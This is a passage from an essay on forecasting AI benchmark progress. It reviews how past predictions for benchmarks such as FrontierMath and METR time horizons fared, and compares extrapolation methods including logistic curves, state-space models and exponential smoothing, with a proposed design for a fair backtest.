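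On Cybench, some participants reasoned that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks. Optimism about AI helped staff of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, do relatively well on this question. But according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, each time by predicting too much progress.

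AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that participants who answered after the o3 announcement were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The later group reacted slightly too much to a surprising result. Choosing the gain in a state-space model poses the same problem, because the gain sets how far the estimate moves after a surprise. OpenAI's own figure for o3 was also higher than the 18.7% that Epoch AI's tests found, so part of the jump was a difference in measurement.

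Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But all participants faced the same five outcomes, so one surprise, such as Cybench, affected every interval for that question. Giving an interval was also optional, and participants who gave one may have been more careful than those who didn't. Only 58% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the outcome. In a separate exercise, Carlini (2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*) asked readers for 90% intervals on AI questions and found them consistently too narrow.

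### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra originally forecast a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Cotra later raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.

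By November the longest reported horizon was about 40 hours. That is at the upper edge of the original interval, 0.7 doublings above its median, and 1.3 doublings below the revised figure. The comparison is rough because the 40-hour figure comes from newer tasks and the year had a month left. So far, though, the revision looks like an overreaction to one noisy measurement.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, giving five a chance of roughly 80% and five roughly 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the first group and one of the second by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the forecasts in mid-August. AI had clearly completed two of the likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's mathematical olympiad, and had probably completed a third. It had arguably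 completed one of the less likely tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, but none of the others. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected, but these counts are compatible with the original probabilities.

Todd missed by much more on FrontierMath. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP forecasting panel, he predicted that the record score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks.

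He did better on METR's 80% horizon. Most of the panel expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, while he forecast six. AI reached three hours in April.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Those two rises are indeed similar on the logit scale, at 0.71 and 0.81 logits, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

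A logistic curve would have avoided the second mistake, but its forecast depends heavily on its starting point. With a ceiling of 100%, a curve through 2% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025 reaches 91% by late September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A curve starting from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024 reaches only 55%. Both starting points became public within weeks of each other, and later data available at the end of 2025 did not make the lower one the obvious choice.

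### Fixed models on newer questions

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a large test of standard time-series methods on AI scores, but the task was different from extrapolating benchmark progress. They kept the models fixed while the questions got newer. They gave 19 open models questions from 12 collections with known dates, such as patents, court cases and medical papers, and calculated each model's score for every year or month of questions. Each method then predicted the same model's score on the next period's questions.

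The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column is based on results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems released between May 2023 and April 2025.

| Method | Yearly, 12 collections | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Damped trend | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
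| ARIMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Same as last period | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average that gives older scores progressively less weight. It gives the same forecast as a state-space model with a drifting level and no slope. A damped trend adds a slope that fades with time. ARIMA models predict from past values and past errors. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained on many kinds of time series.

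Every other method beat the plain average, which gives a ten-year-old score the same weight as last year's. The others differ only slightly, and their ranking changes from column to column. On LiveCodeBench, repeating the last score was best by a narrow margin.

These results do not apply to the frontier, where new models keep replacing old ones and the record tends to rise. Repeating the last value was the worst method in the example with the 13 index records, with an RMSE of 7.7. A fixed model's score can rise or fall as questions change. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific citations and better on newer news questions. Their study supports giving recent results more weight, but it contains no S-curves or forecasts of future models.

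The study also shows why the measure used to judge a forecast must match the forecast's purpose. On monthly data, using the last score as the forecast gave 20% less error than using the average of past scores, but it was worse at picking the best model for the next month. Most of the improvement came from reducing errors that all models shared, such as those caused by an unusually hard set of questions one month. Correcting those errors makes score forecasts more accurate but doesn't change how the models rank.

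### Evidence from older technologies

Researchers who forecast other technologies have had much more data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift and autocorrelated shocks. They then made forecasts from many past dates and compared the errors with a formula for the expected errors. After they adjusted for each technology's noise, the errors for different technologies and forecast horizons followed a single distribution.

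That formula extends the interval used for the five invented scores. If the forecaster estimates the drift and the noise from m past changes, and the shocks are uncorrelated, the expected squared error h periods ahead is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

in units of the estimated noise variance. The first factor is a penalty for estimating the noise from few data. It is 1.2 with twelve past changes, 2 with five and 3 with four. With five yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the expected squared error is 2 × 10 = 20, so the typical miss is about 4.5 times the noise in a single year.

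This is the best evidence that a simple state-space model can produce well-calibrated intervals for technological progress. It applies most directly to quantities without a ceiling, such as the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and only if AI's pace is no more prone to sudden change than that of the 53 technologies. The most useful lesson for AI is to pool errors across benchmarks. A dozen records from one benchmark are too few to test a set of intervals, but errors from dozens of benchmarks might be enough, once each error is divided by its benchmark's noise level.

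Forecasts based on different inputs can still make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts in which cost falls steadily with time (Moore's law) with forecasts in which it falls with the total number of units produced (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would cancel little of the error. Forecasts of AI scores from release date and from training compute may also share their errors.

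Researchers have tested S-curves over long periods on the spread of technologies. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam compared 17 growth-curve models on 25 series of telephone ownership in 15 countries, using RMSE and mean absolute percentage error to judge forecasts of the last 10 or 11 years of data. No AI benchmark has allowed a test that long, because most saturate within a few years. Telephone ownership also has a natural ceiling and spreads from person to person, which makes it better suited to S-curves than AI ability is.

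The closest thing to a direct comparison uses the price of bitcoin. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) fits curves to the price up to each of 11 yearly cutoffs, from 2014 to 2024, and scores their forecasts at six horizons. The methods include a single sigmoid, a sum of three sigmoids, a power law, a random walk with drift, exponential smoothing and a local linear trend. The sum of three sigmoids fitted past prices best, but its forecasts were among the worst at long horizons. Two other flexible curves, a ninth-degree polynomial and a spline, also fitted past prices better than the power law but forecast less accurately at every horizon of a year or more.

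At six months, a naive forecast missed the Bitcoin price by a factor of about 1.8 (an error of 0.265 in base-10 logarithms) and the power law missed it by about 2.0 (0.298), but the difference was not statistically significant. This ranking may not hold for AI, because Bitcoin is a traded asset whose price can fall by half in months. The gap between how well a model fits past data and how well it forecasts is likely to be general, because extra constants can fit noise in any series.

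### What a fair contest would look like

A fair comparison of S-curves and state-space models on AI scores must give both the same information about the ceiling. If the logistic curve's ceiling is estimated from the data while the random walk runs on the logit scale, which fixes the ceiling at 100%, the comparison mostly tests whether knowing the ceiling helps. Each method should therefore run three times: with a ceiling of 100%, with a ceiling taken from an audit of the questions, and with an unknown ceiling that has the same prior in every method.

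The organisers could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the benchmarks by a rule that ignores how their scores developed, and include those that companies later abandoned. For each cutoff, use the scores as published at the time.
2. Enter a no-change forecast, a logistic, a Gompertz, a random walk with drift, a local linear trend and Selukar's semiparametric curve. Add two-step versions that forecast ability first.
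3. Refit everything at each quarterly cutoff, including the sizes of the random shocks, and use only filtered estimates. Forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead.
4. Convert every forecast into a distribution for the record, which cannot fall. Score the central forecasts in percentage points and in logits, and the intervals by coverage and interval score.
5. Average the errors within each benchmark before comparing methods, so that a benchmark with many cutoffs does not count as many independent tests.

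*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* makes 1,728 forecasts from eight starting dates per series but treats each series as one observation. AI benchmarks need a further correction because one event can affect them all. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, for example, would affect nearly every series in a contest between forecasting methods on these benchmarks, so the organisers should also check whether the ranking of methods holds when they leave out any one period.

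Comparing the methods reliably would require many benchmarks. If the difference in error between two methods varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting an average advantage of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 31 independent benchmarks, and detecting an advantage of 1 point takes about 125. Benchmarks from the same organisation are not fully independent. In Costa's audit, results came from 16 sources, but one source contributed so large a share that the effective number of equally sized sources was less than two.

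Real data also contain too few changes of pace to test how each method handles them. Simulated series can include more, and the organisers know the true trend in each. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* uses flat, straight, levelling-off and exponential trends with added noise. For each method, it divides the slope of the forecast by the true slope, so 1 is a correct extrapolation and 0 is a flat forecast. An AI version could add a sudden doubling of pace and a temporary plateau. A logistic fit should win when the simulated scores follow a logistic curve, so it would be more informative to measure how far it falls behind the other methods when they don't.

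Even a careful backtest involves some hindsight, because its organisers know that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and may favour methods that handle such a break in the trend. The safest test would be to publish each method's code and forecasts for new benchmarks before the results exist, then score the forecasts a year later.
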